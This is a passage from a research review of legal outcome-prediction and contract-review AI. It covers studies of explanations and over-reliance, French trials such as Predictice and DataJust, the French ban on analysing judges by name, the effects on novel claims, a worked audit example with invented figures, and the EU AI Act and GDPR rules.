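A helpful explanation would make people more likely both to follow the model's correct answers and to correct its wrong ones. With explanations, participants followed correct answers slightly more often but corrected wrong ones less often, which is consistent with over-reliance. However, the model was seldom wrong. The correction rates of 26.9 and 14.8 percent fit 7 out of 26 answers and 4 out of 27, so the difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that explanations brought no clear improvement. In every condition, people working with the model scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model alone.

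In a smaller follow-up, 43 participants saw only cases that the model had got wrong, with a warning that its answer was probably mistaken. Several said the highlights had helped them find the relevant part of the contract. The model had often located the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so a sensible highlight doesn't mean the answer is right. Some of the answers counted as wrong were disputable. When one of the researchers rechecked 29 of these cases, 11 of the official answers changed, and the participants' F1 score on them rose from 34.9 to 79.4 percent.

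The researchers also gave the highlights to language models that were meant to spot the first model's mistakes and send those cases to a person. The highlights made these models slightly worse at spotting mistakes; with GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 17.5 to 15 percent. All these models are old, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021), Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues gave 61 people case text with highlights based on a prediction model's attention weights. The highlights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy.

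Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) studied highlighting in another legal task, checking machine-written summaries of lawsuits. Reviewers took an average of 83 seconds, down from 148, when attention-based highlights showed which parts of the complaint had influenced the summary, and they said they trusted the summaries more. The study had only two reviewers and did not score the quality of their work, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

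Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested the same software on 206 US law students. Each student read three complaints, answered factual questions and judged whether the plaintiff should win. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with a one-sentence summary, with highlights, or with both. Students with highlights alone took about 16 minutes on average, 30 percent less than students without AI, who took 22. Average accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups, and the students' views of the claims did not shift.

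This experiment is the best evidence that highlights can help, but mainly as a reading aid. The highlights came from the process of writing the summary, but the fastest students saw them without the summary, so the highlights weren't explaining anything to them. Students who had both were 85.4 percent accurate, which is not significantly different from the 87.7 percent for students who had only the summary. Two attorneys had judged 58 of 100 summaries ready to publish, and the researchers used only complaints from that group, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would make students trust a bad summary.

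A related worry is that readers will skip text the software doesn't highlight. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, recorded which text was on the students' screens each second and found that highlights didn't change how the students divided their time among the parts of a complaint.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a randomised experiment outside law in which people relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make predictions easier to interpret. If lawyers react the same way, the lists of similar cases that prediction tools show could make a bad forecast more persuasive.

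Explanations probably help most when they make an answer quick to check. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made answers sufficiently easier to check or when people had an incentive to engage with the task. A contract-review tool that points to a clause meets the first condition, since a lawyer can read the clause in seconds. A tool that predicts court outcomes can't meet it in the same way, because nobody can check the prediction until the court rules.

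No controlled study appears to have given judges predictions with and without explanations. The existing studies tested whether risk scores changed judges' decisions about bail or sentencing. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews this research and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects. Nielsen and colleagues' review describes a study in Virginia, where judges departed from the scores to be more lenient with young defendants and less lenient with Black defendants. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the scores would not have revealed this disparity, because it came from the judges' decisions to depart from them.

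### Must a legal explanation give legal reasons?

Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to explain a forecast by its statistical causes. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* argues that legal decisions need justifications that are based on legal norms and open to challenge, which scores for individual features can't provide. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) recommends explanations in the form of an argument, with a claim, its grounds and any exceptions, because legal disputes have the same structure. A tenant could answer such an explanation by showing that an exception applies to her, but could do little with a score showing that the word "arrears" contributed 0.12 to the forecast.

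Branting agrees that explanations for judges and people without lawyers should use legal concepts or facts of the case, but thinks other correlations can also help some users. A litigator deciding whether to settle may find it very useful to know that results vary with the judge or the opposing law firm, even though neither affects the merits.

Medvedeva and McBride argue that whether a prediction needs legal reasons depends on who uses it. They consider legal reasons essential if a system replaces a judge, because the losing side must be able to challenge the result. They also consider them essential in tools for people without lawyers, who otherwise couldn't make sense of a forecast. In tools for lawyers, they consider legal reasons desirable but not essential, since lawyers should give clients their own explanation of the likely outcome.

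If a model relies on word frequencies or the judge's identity, a legal argument added afterwards doesn't describe how it reached the forecast. Medvedeva and McBride acknowledge this about systems that attach legal justifications to a machine-learning prediction. Namazov and colleagues cite a reply from Elena Esposito, who argues that the decision needs explaining, not the machine's internal process. Her argument works for a judge who adopts the reasons, signs them and can be overturned on appeal, but it works less well for a forecast. For example, a tool might give a motion to dismiss an 80 percent chance of success because the judge grants most such motions, then write that the complaint fails to state a claim. The plaintiff may then pay to rewrite a complaint that had nothing wrong with it.

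According to Medvedeva and McBride, an explanation is useful in most settings only if it rests on law, concerns a future judgment and has passed a suitable test of its legal soundness. In 2023 they knew of no system that met all three conditions. Vichara's explanations take the right legal form but concern rulings the court has already made. A two-stage model could come closer to meeting the conditions if it extracted its facts from complaints or briefs, because its forecast would come from the legal factors in its explanation.

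## Recorded use and expected effects on clients, judges and the law

Most of the experiments described so far took place outside ordinary legal work. Interviews and official replies to parliament describe how French judges tried a prediction tool in their own courts. Critics also expect larger effects, on which clients lawyers accept and how the law develops, but these are still mostly forecasts.

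### The Predictice trial at Rennes and Douai

In spring 2017, judges at the courts of appeal in Rennes and Douai tested software from the French company Predictice. The software calculated how much compensation courts had awarded in past cases. The justice ministry told a senator in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2017) that the software needed marked improvement and, as it stood, added nothing for judges who already had very good tools for analysing case law. The ministry's reply does not name the company, but Artificial Lawyer's *French Magistrates See ‘No Additional Value’ in Predictive Legal AI* (2017) quotes a ministry statement naming Predictice. In January 2020 the ministry told a deputy, Jean-Michel Mis, in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique*, that judges and lawyers agreed the software did not suit their needs.

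Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) interviewed the project's leader and four judges for *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*. The four judges, who were about half of the participants at one of the two courts, were probably the more committed half. The paper uses a pseudonym for the company, but the date, the prize and the two appeal courts match the Predictice trial. All four judges tried the software a few times and then lost interest. They complained that it returned too many irrelevant results and didn't let them add their own search criteria properly.

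The project also had problems unrelated to prediction. Many judges saw only a degraded version of the product because their court computers were old, and some visiting judges couldn't connect to the wifi. The project leader had hoped the judges would discuss their cases with one another, as his business customers did, but each judge worked alone.

The judges also had their own tools. One division used a spreadsheet to calculate suggested compensation for unfair dismissal from the employee's age and length of service. For bodily injuries, judges could consult an indicative national guide that other judges wrote and updated. Predictice had to improve on these tools, which helps explain why the ministry concluded that it added nothing.

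The trial is good evidence that one early product didn't fit the work of a few appeal judges. It doesn't show how accurate the product was, because neither the ministry nor the interviewers report an error rate, and it provides little evidence about products on sale now. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (*Droit et intelligence artificielle*, 2025) chose two other French tools to evaluate in a project that began in December 2020. By the time they reported, one no longer existed and the publisher of the other planned to replace it with a generative product.

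### France's ban on analysing judges by name

The judges in the trial did show interest in one function, which several used to check whether their own decisions were above or below the average. One pointed out to a colleague that the colleague's were below it. Two years later, France made it a crime to use judges' names for comparisons of this kind.

*Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) proposed banning any reuse of the identity of judges or court clerks that has the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional conduct. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban came with a plan to publish court decisions as open data, generally with the judges' names left in.

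Terlier and his fellow deputies wanted to prevent profiling and rankings, such as data showing that one judge is harsher than another, or finds for women more often than for men. There are good reasons to protect judges from such claims. A judge's rate may be based on ten cases, or on a different mix of cases from a colleague's, and a newspaper or a losing party may ignore both problems. Judges might also start to rule with their statistics in mind. The judges Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed were very protective of their independence, and some of their colleagues had objected even to a template that fixed the order of paragraphs in a judgment.

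But if a judge does favour one sex in similar cases, as in the deputies' example, the public loses information that people appearing before that judge have a strong interest in having. Researchers in France who compared named judges, as others have done with US asylum judges, would risk prosecution, because the amendment makes no exception for research.

Researchers can still compare judges without naming them, as Zambrano did with custody rulings, but a litigant can't learn from such a study whether her own judge is unusual. Court managers already compare how quickly judges work. A family judge told Hyde and colleagues that the court counts how many cases each judge completes and how long cases have been pending.

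The ban still has wide support among professionals. In *L'intelligence artificielle et les professions du droit*, senators Frassa and de La Gontrie (2024) report a broad consensus for keeping France's legal limits on predictive justice. Litigants may disagree, since they would gain most from the scrutiny. An exception for research that publishes its methods and sample sizes would restore much of that scrutiny without letting companies sell rankings.

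### DataJust, the state's own tool

The French justice ministry also tried to build its own tool, DataJust, which was meant to give victims, insurers, lawyers and judges a free official guide to compensation for bodily injuries. A decree of 27 March 2020 authorised the project for two years. In May 2020 the ministry told the Assemblée nationale that the aim was to find out whether such a guide was feasible.

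The ministry collected appeal decisions from 2017 to 2019. Six lawyers annotated them so that software could learn to extract the victim's characteristics, the injuries, and the sums that each side proposed and the court awarded. *DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the ministry's civil-law department (Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau), describes problems with the judgments. Some omitted the victim's date of birth or the severity scores for the injuries, and others awarded sums that didn't reflect the full value of the injury.

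If a hospital's mistake deprived a patient of only a 40 percent chance of avoiding an injury, and the court values that injury at €100,000, it awards €40,000. Software that records €40,000 as the value of the injury will give the next victim far too low an estimate. The DataJust team corrected such cases by entering the full amount by hand.

The ministry decided on 13 January 2022 to abandon the project, according to the trade site ActuIA, which cites the magazine Acteurs Publics. The department's presentation five months later is the best official account of the difficulties, though it doesn't give them as the reasons for the decision. Each judgment contained a very large number of details to extract, and there were few judgments to learn from. The work still needed heavy human supervision, and the team could not guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques of the time.

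Language models now do much of this extraction, so a second attempt would probably need fewer annotators. The models still couldn't recover a date of birth that the judgment omits, or increase the number of judgments on rare injuries.

Critics feared that an official guide would freeze compensation at past levels. Defenders answered that it would only be indicative, and that lawyers and judges already relied on unofficial guides. The project ended before anyone could find out who was right. A deputy, Patrick Hetzel (2022), asked what the project had cost and whether the ministry meant to keep data that the decree required it to delete. His question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended that June.

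### Use by law firms, insurers and funders

Private use is less well documented, because law firms don't have to report to parliament on how their software performed. Alexander reports that Morgan & Morgan, a very large American personal injury firm, analyses data on settlements and court proceedings to decide how to prepare its cases. Dentons, a global law firm, set up a laboratory and investment arm that funds outcome prediction among other tools. She also says that litigation funders, accounting firms and companies that insure against legal costs invest in the technology. The company that Licoppe and Dumoulin studied sold mainly to law firms and insurers.

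These accounts show who had the tools by about 2022, but not how often a forecast changed a settlement offer or led a firm or funder to refuse a case. The missing information matters because Alexander's main worry is about cases that never start.

### When an accurate forecast keeps a claim out of court

Alexander argues that outcome predictors could harm people whose claims are new or unpopular, even if the tools work, have ample data and give clear explanations. Most criticism of these tools is about their mistakes.

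Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. had twins by artificial insemination during her relationship with Elisa B., and the court had to decide whether Elisa owed child support after the couple separated. The statute used the words "mother" and "father", and no California court had ruled on such a case. The court concluded that Elisa had to pay, reasoning by analogy from earlier disputes, including some about men and women who were not a child's biological parents and one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son.

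Alexander imagined Emily asking a lawyer for help, and the lawyer checking how often similar claims had won. A prediction tool would probably have given the claim a very low score, since there were no similar claims and the result depended on several analogies. Alexander doubted that software could make those analogies, but current language models can build an argument from loosely related precedents. Even so, a model that can write Emily's argument may reasonably give it a one-in-five chance of persuading the court.

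A lawyer who is paid only if she wins has a financial reason to refuse a case with a low chance of success. If each case takes $20,000 of her time and a win brings a $30,000 fee, she breaks even by winning two-thirds of her cases. After costs, a routine claim with an 80 percent chance of success earns her $4,000 on average, while a novel claim with a 20 percent chance loses her $14,000. She may therefore refuse the novel claim even if the forecast is perfectly accurate and she has no prejudice against the client.

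Her refusal can also make the next forecast worse. Suppose 20 of every 100 such claimants would win with a lawyer, but every lawyer refuses them. Some go to court alone, and only 5 in 100 of those win. A model trained on those results will predict a 5 percent chance of winning, which is accurate for people without lawyers but understates the chance with one.

Alexander is also concerned about people with a bad record. An old conviction may make it harder for a tenant to fight an eviction, and a lower score from a model would then be accurate, but a creative lawyer might notice something else in the case that could win it. Alexander argues that reducing people to the features that best predict their results also injures their dignity, since it can define them by the worst thing they have done.

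Some evidence suggests that lawyers select cases this way, though it predates the widespread use of such software. In research done in 2014 and 2015, Alexander, Zev Eigen and Camille Gear Rich found that employment lawyers had a low opinion of discrimination claims and were moving towards claims for unpaid wages and overtime, which are easier to prove. As a result, even people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer.

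That study supports the first step of the argument, that lawyers turn away whole categories of claim when they expect to lose. It can't show that software makes this worse, because the lawyers relied on their own judgment. A tool might confirm their pessimism or show that some kinds of discrimination claim succeed more often than they thought.

When Alexander wrote her chapter, around 2022, she knew of no study that had measured the tools' effect on which clients lawyers accept. She calls the direction of the effect an open question. Researchers can't answer it from court records, which leave out people whom every lawyer turned away. They would need firms' records of everyone who asked for help before and after the firms adopted a tool, and the same records from similar firms that didn't.

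### Cheaper advice and riskier cases

Alexander also gives the case for the tools. Clients pay lawyers partly to estimate their chances, which is hard when the law is vague or a judge has wide discretion. If software makes these estimates cheaper, lawyers can advise more people for the same money and waste less time on hopeless cases.

Some people could use a forecast without a lawyer. A worker who learns that claims like hers usually succeed may decide to go to court alone. She would still have to cope with the court's procedures, which Alexander suggests courts might need to simplify. The forecast would also have to be based on the cases of workers who represented themselves, since workers with lawyers may do much better.

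Better forecasts might also help lawyers take more risks, because a firm with steady income from safe cases can afford to lose some others. This works best when the risky case could bring in a lot of money. A claim with a 20 percent chance of a $200,000 fee is worth $40,000 on average. If it costs $20,000 to bring, it is a good investment for a firm that can survive losing four times out of five. The $30,000 claim in the earlier example remains a bad investment however many safe cases the firm has. A child-support claim like Emily's offers no large award to pay a lawyer from, so she would have needed a lawyer willing to lose money.

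Forecasting software could also help lawyers find neglected areas of law. Alexander describes Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer who discovered by accident that his clients had unpaid wage claims and built one of the busiest wage practices in the country. Employment lawyers later came to prefer wage claims to discrimination claims, so a change in how lawyers choose cases can help one group of workers while another loses its lawyers.

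### Fewer new cases for the law to learn from

If fewer unusual claims reached court, the loss would go beyond the clients, because judges in common-law systems such as that of the United States develop the law by deciding new kinds of dispute. Alexander takes an example from the legal scholar Charles Barzun. The federal ban on sex discrimination at work doesn't mention sexual harassment, but the courts came to accept the argument, developed by the lawyer and academic Catharine MacKinnon, that harassment is a form of discrimination. A model trained only on rulings from before then would have had no successful harassment claims to learn from.

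Alexander argues that if lawyers bring only the kinds of case that have won before, courts will hear fewer new facts and arguments. The result would be a "super stare decisis", an exaggerated form of the rule that courts follow precedent. David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach, whom she quotes, make the same argument and warn that prediction could end up "draining the law of its capacity to adapt to new developments". They add that the legal system would lose legitimacy if computers settled disputes that people used to argue publicly in court, even if every prediction were correct. Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues similarly fear in *The Devil in the Detail* that AI could silence discussion between the people involved in a legal matter.

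The French judges expected the opposite effect on their own work. They thought that if lawyers on both sides knew the likely award, they could settle routine disputes, leaving the court with a larger share of complex or rare cases. Licoppe and Dumoulin are cautious about this because supporters of faster criminal procedures in France had made the same promise, and those procedures instead put more pressure on judges and prosecutors to get through cases.

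Prediction tools could lead more routine cases to settle and also lead lawyers to refuse novel ones. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases a year, 50 of them novel. If 550 routine cases settle and lawyers refuse half of the novel ones, the court will hear 425 cases, 25 of them novel. The share of novel cases will rise from 5 to almost 6 percent, although their number will halve. Researchers testing the theory that prediction stops the law from developing should therefore count novel cases rather than measure their share.

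Even a large fall in the number of novel claims might do proportionately less harm to the law, because one ruling by a high court can settle a question for everyone. The law could keep developing if lawyers still took the best of these claims. The danger is greatest where nobody can tell in advance which ones those are.

Prediction tools could also fix the law in place by influencing judges. Hyde and colleagues ask whether these tools will give the rulings of ordinary courts the force of a rule. If judges see that the average award is €10,000 and begin to follow it, the average becomes a norm that no legislature passed. Supporters of the tools see this as an advantage because similar cases would get similar results. One family judge told Hyde and colleagues that courts may reasonably differ if people in Marseille consider 100 a fair payment and people in Dunkirk 200. A parent in Marseille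 might object to receiving half as much as a parent in Dunkirk for a child with the same needs.

### Alexander's safeguards

Alexander proposes that no firm or legal organisation should decide whether to accept a client on a score alone. This rule would be easy to adopt and would cost little money, but a busy lawyer could comply by glancing at the file and confirming the refusal. The rule would be stronger if firms also recorded their reasons and had a second lawyer review a sample of the refusals.

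Her technical proposals are harder to carry out. She wants developers and funders to invest in software that reasons better by analogy. She also suggests training models on extra examples of novel claims that won, so that they predict better odds for unusual cases. This training could make the forecasts too high. A lawyer who accepts ten claims rated at 40 percent and wins one or two will stop trusting the tool. Developers could instead have the software warn when it has found few comparable cases and show a wide range of uncertainty. The lawyer would then know that a low score reflects missing evidence rather than many past defeats.

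Alexander's last safeguard relies on lawyers who don't choose cases for profit. Some take cases to change the law or correct an old injustice, and may accept a claim because it is unusual. She asks government agencies to study how private lawyers use prediction tools and to bring the kinds of cases those lawyers neglect. *Elisa B.* supports this proposal because, in the real dispute, a county district attorney filed the child support claim, so it didn't depend on a private lawyer's estimate of the odds.

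### Who can afford a forecast

Engstrom and Gelbach expect prediction tools to arrive first where data are plentiful, disputes are repetitive and a frequent litigant stands to profit. A landlord with hundreds of evictions a year fits this description, unlike a tenant facing her first. Alexander adds that much of the litigation affecting poorer people takes place in state courts, whose records are often scattered and badly managed. Data for these cases are expensive to collect, and the clients have little money to spend on prediction tools.

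Alexander found few tools built for people who can't afford a lawyer, and the two she describes don't predict anything. Philadelphia's legal-aid service uses one to check whether a person can have a criminal record cleared and to help with the forms. A law-school clinic in Pennsylvania built the other, which asks parents in child-support cases questions to determine whether they have grounds for appeal. Alexander proposes that the 100 largest American firms spend part of their budgets for free legal work on prediction tools for these clients.

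Use of these tools is also uneven among lawyers. In Lex Machina's 2026 survey, analytics were about twice as common at firms with more than 50 lawyers as at smaller ones. Frassa and de La Gontrie warn that uneven adoption of generative AI among French lawyers could leave the parties to a case unequal in court. They also describe a growing gap between lawyers, who are buying the tools, and judges, whose computer equipment has long been underfunded. A judge may then receive statistics from one side that neither the other side nor the court can check.

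The divide is sometimes between clients of large and small firms rather than between rich and poor. An injured person represented by a large firm like Morgan & Morgan benefits from data on thousands of earlier clients. She would get little of that benefit from a small firm, however good its lawyers.

Access to the same figures can change what people accept in a settlement. One judge told Licoppe and Dumoulin that insurers' offers tended to be lower than court awards for similar injuries. If courts usually award €30,000 for an injury and the insurer offers €20,000, a victim who doesn't know the usual award may accept, while one who does can hold out for more. DataJust would have given victims the usual award for free. Without such a public guide, victims depend on the information they or their lawyers can afford.

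## Proposed audits and the legal rules on transparency

Lawyers could judge these tools much better with audits, which are structured checks of a tool's data, accuracy, errors or bias. The new AI laws of the European Union and Colorado don't require audits for most tools that lawyers use, so vendors and their customers will largely decide whether audits happen.

### Medvedeva and McBride's checklist

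Medvedeva and McBride end their survey of prediction research with a checklist for developers. The checklist has them identify who will need the tool, for what purpose and at what stage of a dispute. They then check whether the test data match the information that user would have at that stage. They also decide whether the tool must explain its forecasts, and list the harm that wrong forecasts could do to people and to the law.

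The choice of user comes first because it determines the right test data. The European Court of Human Rights publishes summaries of pending cases only after it has accepted an application, so they suit tests of a tool for applicants who are considering a settlement. A tool for someone still deciding whether to apply should be tested on her own account and any judgments from her national courts, usually in her own language. A law firm's tool should be tested on the firm's written submissions.

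Structured data can fail the check too. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model that uses the value of the claim, which could mean the sum the claimant asked for or a sum determined during the proceedings. A claimant who needs a forecast at the start of a case knows only the sum she asked for. Medvedeva and McBride therefore recommend testing such models on data that users provide. ADELE, an academic tool for Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases, lets users enter their own claims, but its developers neither trained nor evaluated it on text entered by users.

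The checklist would have exposed the leakage in most of the 171 papers surveyed, with almost no effort. It is less useful to a buyer, because developers answer it themselves and it requires no baseline, minimum accuracy or error rates by group. Medvedeva later listed unreliable updates and over-reliance among the limitations of legal technology, and a checklist that a developer completes before launch can't detect either.

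### What other proposals could detect

Each of these proposals would catch different faults. The table also suggests who could reasonably pay.

| Proposal | Faults it could reveal | Who could pay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data and models | Missing courts, old training data, uses the developer never tested | Vendor | Errors the vendor hasn't found or doesn't report |
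| Shared test questions | Missing cases, confusing filters, different counting rules | Law libraries, bar associations | Errors common to all the products, unless testers check the answers by hand |
| Independent access for testers | Inflated accuracy claims, overconfident forecasts | Research funders, or vendors through a common fund | Faults that appear only in customers' private documents |
| Bias tests by group | Errors that fall more heavily on some people | Vendor, research funders | Bias in the rulings, and people who never reached court |
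| Logs of versions, inputs and outputs | Unannounced changes, lawyers who accept nearly every answer | Vendor and law firm | Whether a logged answer was right |
| Audit rights in the customer's contract | Errors on the customer's own cases or contracts | Customer | Problems that affect only other customers |

Medvedeva and McBride suggest describing each tool in a model card, a short standard document that sets out a model's intended users, uses, benefits and harms. A card is only as reliable as the vendor's own tests, but it commits the vendor to specific claims that others can check.

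Testers need to regularly replace shared questions, like those the law librarians put to seven analytics products. Vendors who know the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the rest of the database. Testers also need access that a vendor can't withdraw after seeing its score, as vendors could in the Vals AI study.

An audit clause should give the customer notice of each new version, the right to test it on her own material and permission to share the results. A firm with 1,000 lawyers can probably negotiate this, but a sole practitioner usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Bar associations could negotiate one clause for all their members, or commission one audit and publish it.

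### A worked audit of an outcome predictor

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that predicts whether US federal judges will grant motions to dismiss. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor tests the tool as a defendant's lawyer would use it on the day she files the motion, when her client must decide whether to offer a settlement. The tool may therefore use the complaint, the motion and the docket up to that day, but not the plaintiff's reply, which comes later.

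The auditor tests the tool on motions filed after the vendor freezes one version of it. Over the next three months, the auditor draws 620 new motions at random and records the forecast for each on its filing day. No ruling exists yet, so none can leak into the forecast, even if the tool is a language model that can search the web. A year later, judges have ruled on 500 of the motions. The other 120 are still pending, or the parties have settled or withdrawn them. The auditor reports that number because the results may not hold for such cases.

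To check the vendor's records, two lawyers read all 500 rulings and label each one under a rule they fixed in advance, which covers motions granted in part. A third lawyer settles disagreements. If the vendor's database has the wrong result for 25 of the 500, the vendor's own accuracy figures are based on data with a 5 percent error rate. The auditor also searches a sample of dockets by hand for rulings missing from the database.

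Judges granted 290 of the 500 motions, so always predicting "granted" would be right 58 percent of the time. A better baseline, which predicts whatever the judge has done more often in the past, gets 320 right, or 64 percent. The tool gets 350 right, or 70 percent. In 85 cases the tool was right and the judge's record wrong, and in 55 cases the reverse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2 percent of the time. The tool therefore probably does improve on the better baseline, but only by six percentage points, which is much less than the 70 percent figure alone suggests.

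**Stated probabilities.** The auditor then groups the forecasts and compares each group with what the judges did.

| Average forecast | Motions | Granted | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 40% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The average forecast for the 500 motions is 58 percent, which matches the actual grant rate, so checking only the average would reveal no problem. But the forecasts are too extreme at both ends. A client with a 90 percent forecast has closer to an 80 percent chance, and one with a 10 percent forecast has about a 25 percent chance. The vendor could adjust the displayed probabilities to correct this, then test the adjustment on new cases.

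The auditor can compare the tool's errors for plaintiffs with and without lawyers, because dockets show who has one. In 210 cases, the judge denied the motion to dismiss and the plaintiff could continue. The tool had wrongly predicted dismissal for 62 of the 180 plaintiffs with lawyers (34 percent) and 18 of the 30 without (60 percent). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the second group is so small, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. Defendants who trusted the tool would offer too little to settle with people representing themselves, who are also the least able to recognise a low offer.

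An auditor can test a prediction tool by altering facts in the complaints it analyzes. For example, the auditor changes only the plaintiff's name and pronouns in 200 complaints and runs each version several times. If forecasts move by one point between identical runs but fall by four when the name and pronouns change, those details are influencing the result. The auditor also changes a fact that should matter, such as moving the events back far enough that the deadline for suing has passed. Without this second test, a tool that gave every complaint the same forecast would pass.

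If the tool explains its forecasts, the auditor also tests whether the explanations reflect how it reached them, for example by removing the passages it cites to see whether the forecast changes. The auditor repeats the main measurements after each major update, because results for the audited version may not apply to the new one.

### Changes for a contract reviewer

To audit a tool that reviews contracts, two lawyers should create the answer key by each marking every contract in full, without seeing the tool's output. The auditor should publish how often the lawyers agreed. The sample should resemble the buyer's own work and include extra contracts with unusual wording, and the auditor should report the results for those extra contracts separately.

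Measuring a tool's recall on rare clauses requires more examples than most buyers have. To be 95 percent confident that a tool finds more than 95 percent of change-of-control clauses, an auditor needs to test it on 59 of them, and the tool must find them all. Several firms could pool their examples.

The auditor should test the playbook separately from the software, since better software can't correct a bad rule. Lawyers can rate whether each proposed edit protects the client and whether the other side would accept it, without knowing if a person or a tool wrote it.

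Auditors can also test contract-review tools by altering the facts. Renaming the parties, moving a clause to another page or rewording it without changing its meaning should not affect the tool's findings, but switching the client from buyer to supplier should.

### Whom the EU AI Act binds

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a), on justice, covers systems for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration (SpringLex, 2024). The Act classes these uses as high-risk to address "potential biases, errors and opacity" (DATUREX, *Recital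 61*).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that tools for parties and their lawyers fall outside point 8(a), because parties don't act on a court's behalf. A damages predictor is therefore likely to be high-risk if a judge uses it to assess a case, but not if the claimant's lawyer does. A court-appointed expert can count as acting for the judge, but one hired by a party doesn't. The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, so a regulator can't extend it to lawyers' tools by analogy.

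The European Commission gives examples of how the rule would apply to software for courts:

| Software used by a court | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | Yes |
| Suggests precedents and how they apply to the facts | Yes |
| Searches judgments by keyword or area of law | No |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialisation | No |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | No, under an exemption for minor tasks |
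| Sorts claims and recommends whether to admit them | Yes |

These examples don't include outcome predictors. A predictor that analyses the facts of a case for a judge would probably count, since software can assist in applying the law without recommending a decision. It is less clear whether a tool like Pre/Dicta would count, because it relies heavily on facts about the judge. Its vendor could argue that the software doesn't interpret facts or law, but then the Act would not cover a tool with a particularly weak connection to the merits.

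Requiring a human to approve the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category because, according to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. A vendor that sells one product to both courts and law firms may also struggle to avoid the category. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes those purposes throughout its documentation.

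In arbitration, the category applies only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A tool that helps an arbitrator decide a case is usually covered, but one used in mediation that ends in a non-binding recommendation is not. In consumer disputes, a separate EU directive, amended in 2025, requires dispute bodies to tell the parties about automated decision-making and lets the parties ask for human review.

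These duties don't apply yet. The deadline for AI systems used in justice has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The EU Council gave the change its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. That duty may help someone who uses a legal chatbot, but they won't learn from it how often the chatbot is wrong.

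The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines will remain non-binding even after adoption, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But the Act's words "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" leave little room to include a lawyer who advises her own client.

One reasonable argument for treating courts more strictly than lawyers is that a judge's decision binds the parties, whereas a client can ignore her lawyer's advice or consult another lawyer. This protection fails if most lawyers in her field use the same tool and it rates her claim poorly. Medvedeva and McBride would go further than the Act. They think judges shouldn't use predictions to decide cases, or even compare a draft decision with a forecast.

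### The limits of data-protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to tools used by lawyers as well as courts, but it helps only in some situations. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and authorisation by law. A lawyer who reads a forecast and then decides for herself hasn't made a decision based solely on automated processing.

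In 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. By analogy, a firm that refuses nearly every client with a score below 30 percent might fall under Article 22 even if a lawyer formally approves each refusal. The client would have to prove how the firm used a score she may not know exists.

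People subject to automated decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that they are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The explanation concerns one person's data, so it doesn't reveal error rates for a group. A company that loses a deal because software missed a clause has no such right, since the GDPR protects only individuals.

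### Guidance for judges and lawyers

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018 through its commission on the efficiency of justice. The charter sets out five principles: fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. Under the transparency principle, authorities should allow external audits. The charter also addresses private companies that process court decisions, so it is broader than point 8(a), but it is not legally binding. In 2023 the commission added a tool for checking systems against these principles. In a 2024 note, its working group advised judicial staff to check any answers they get from generative AI and to protect confidential data.

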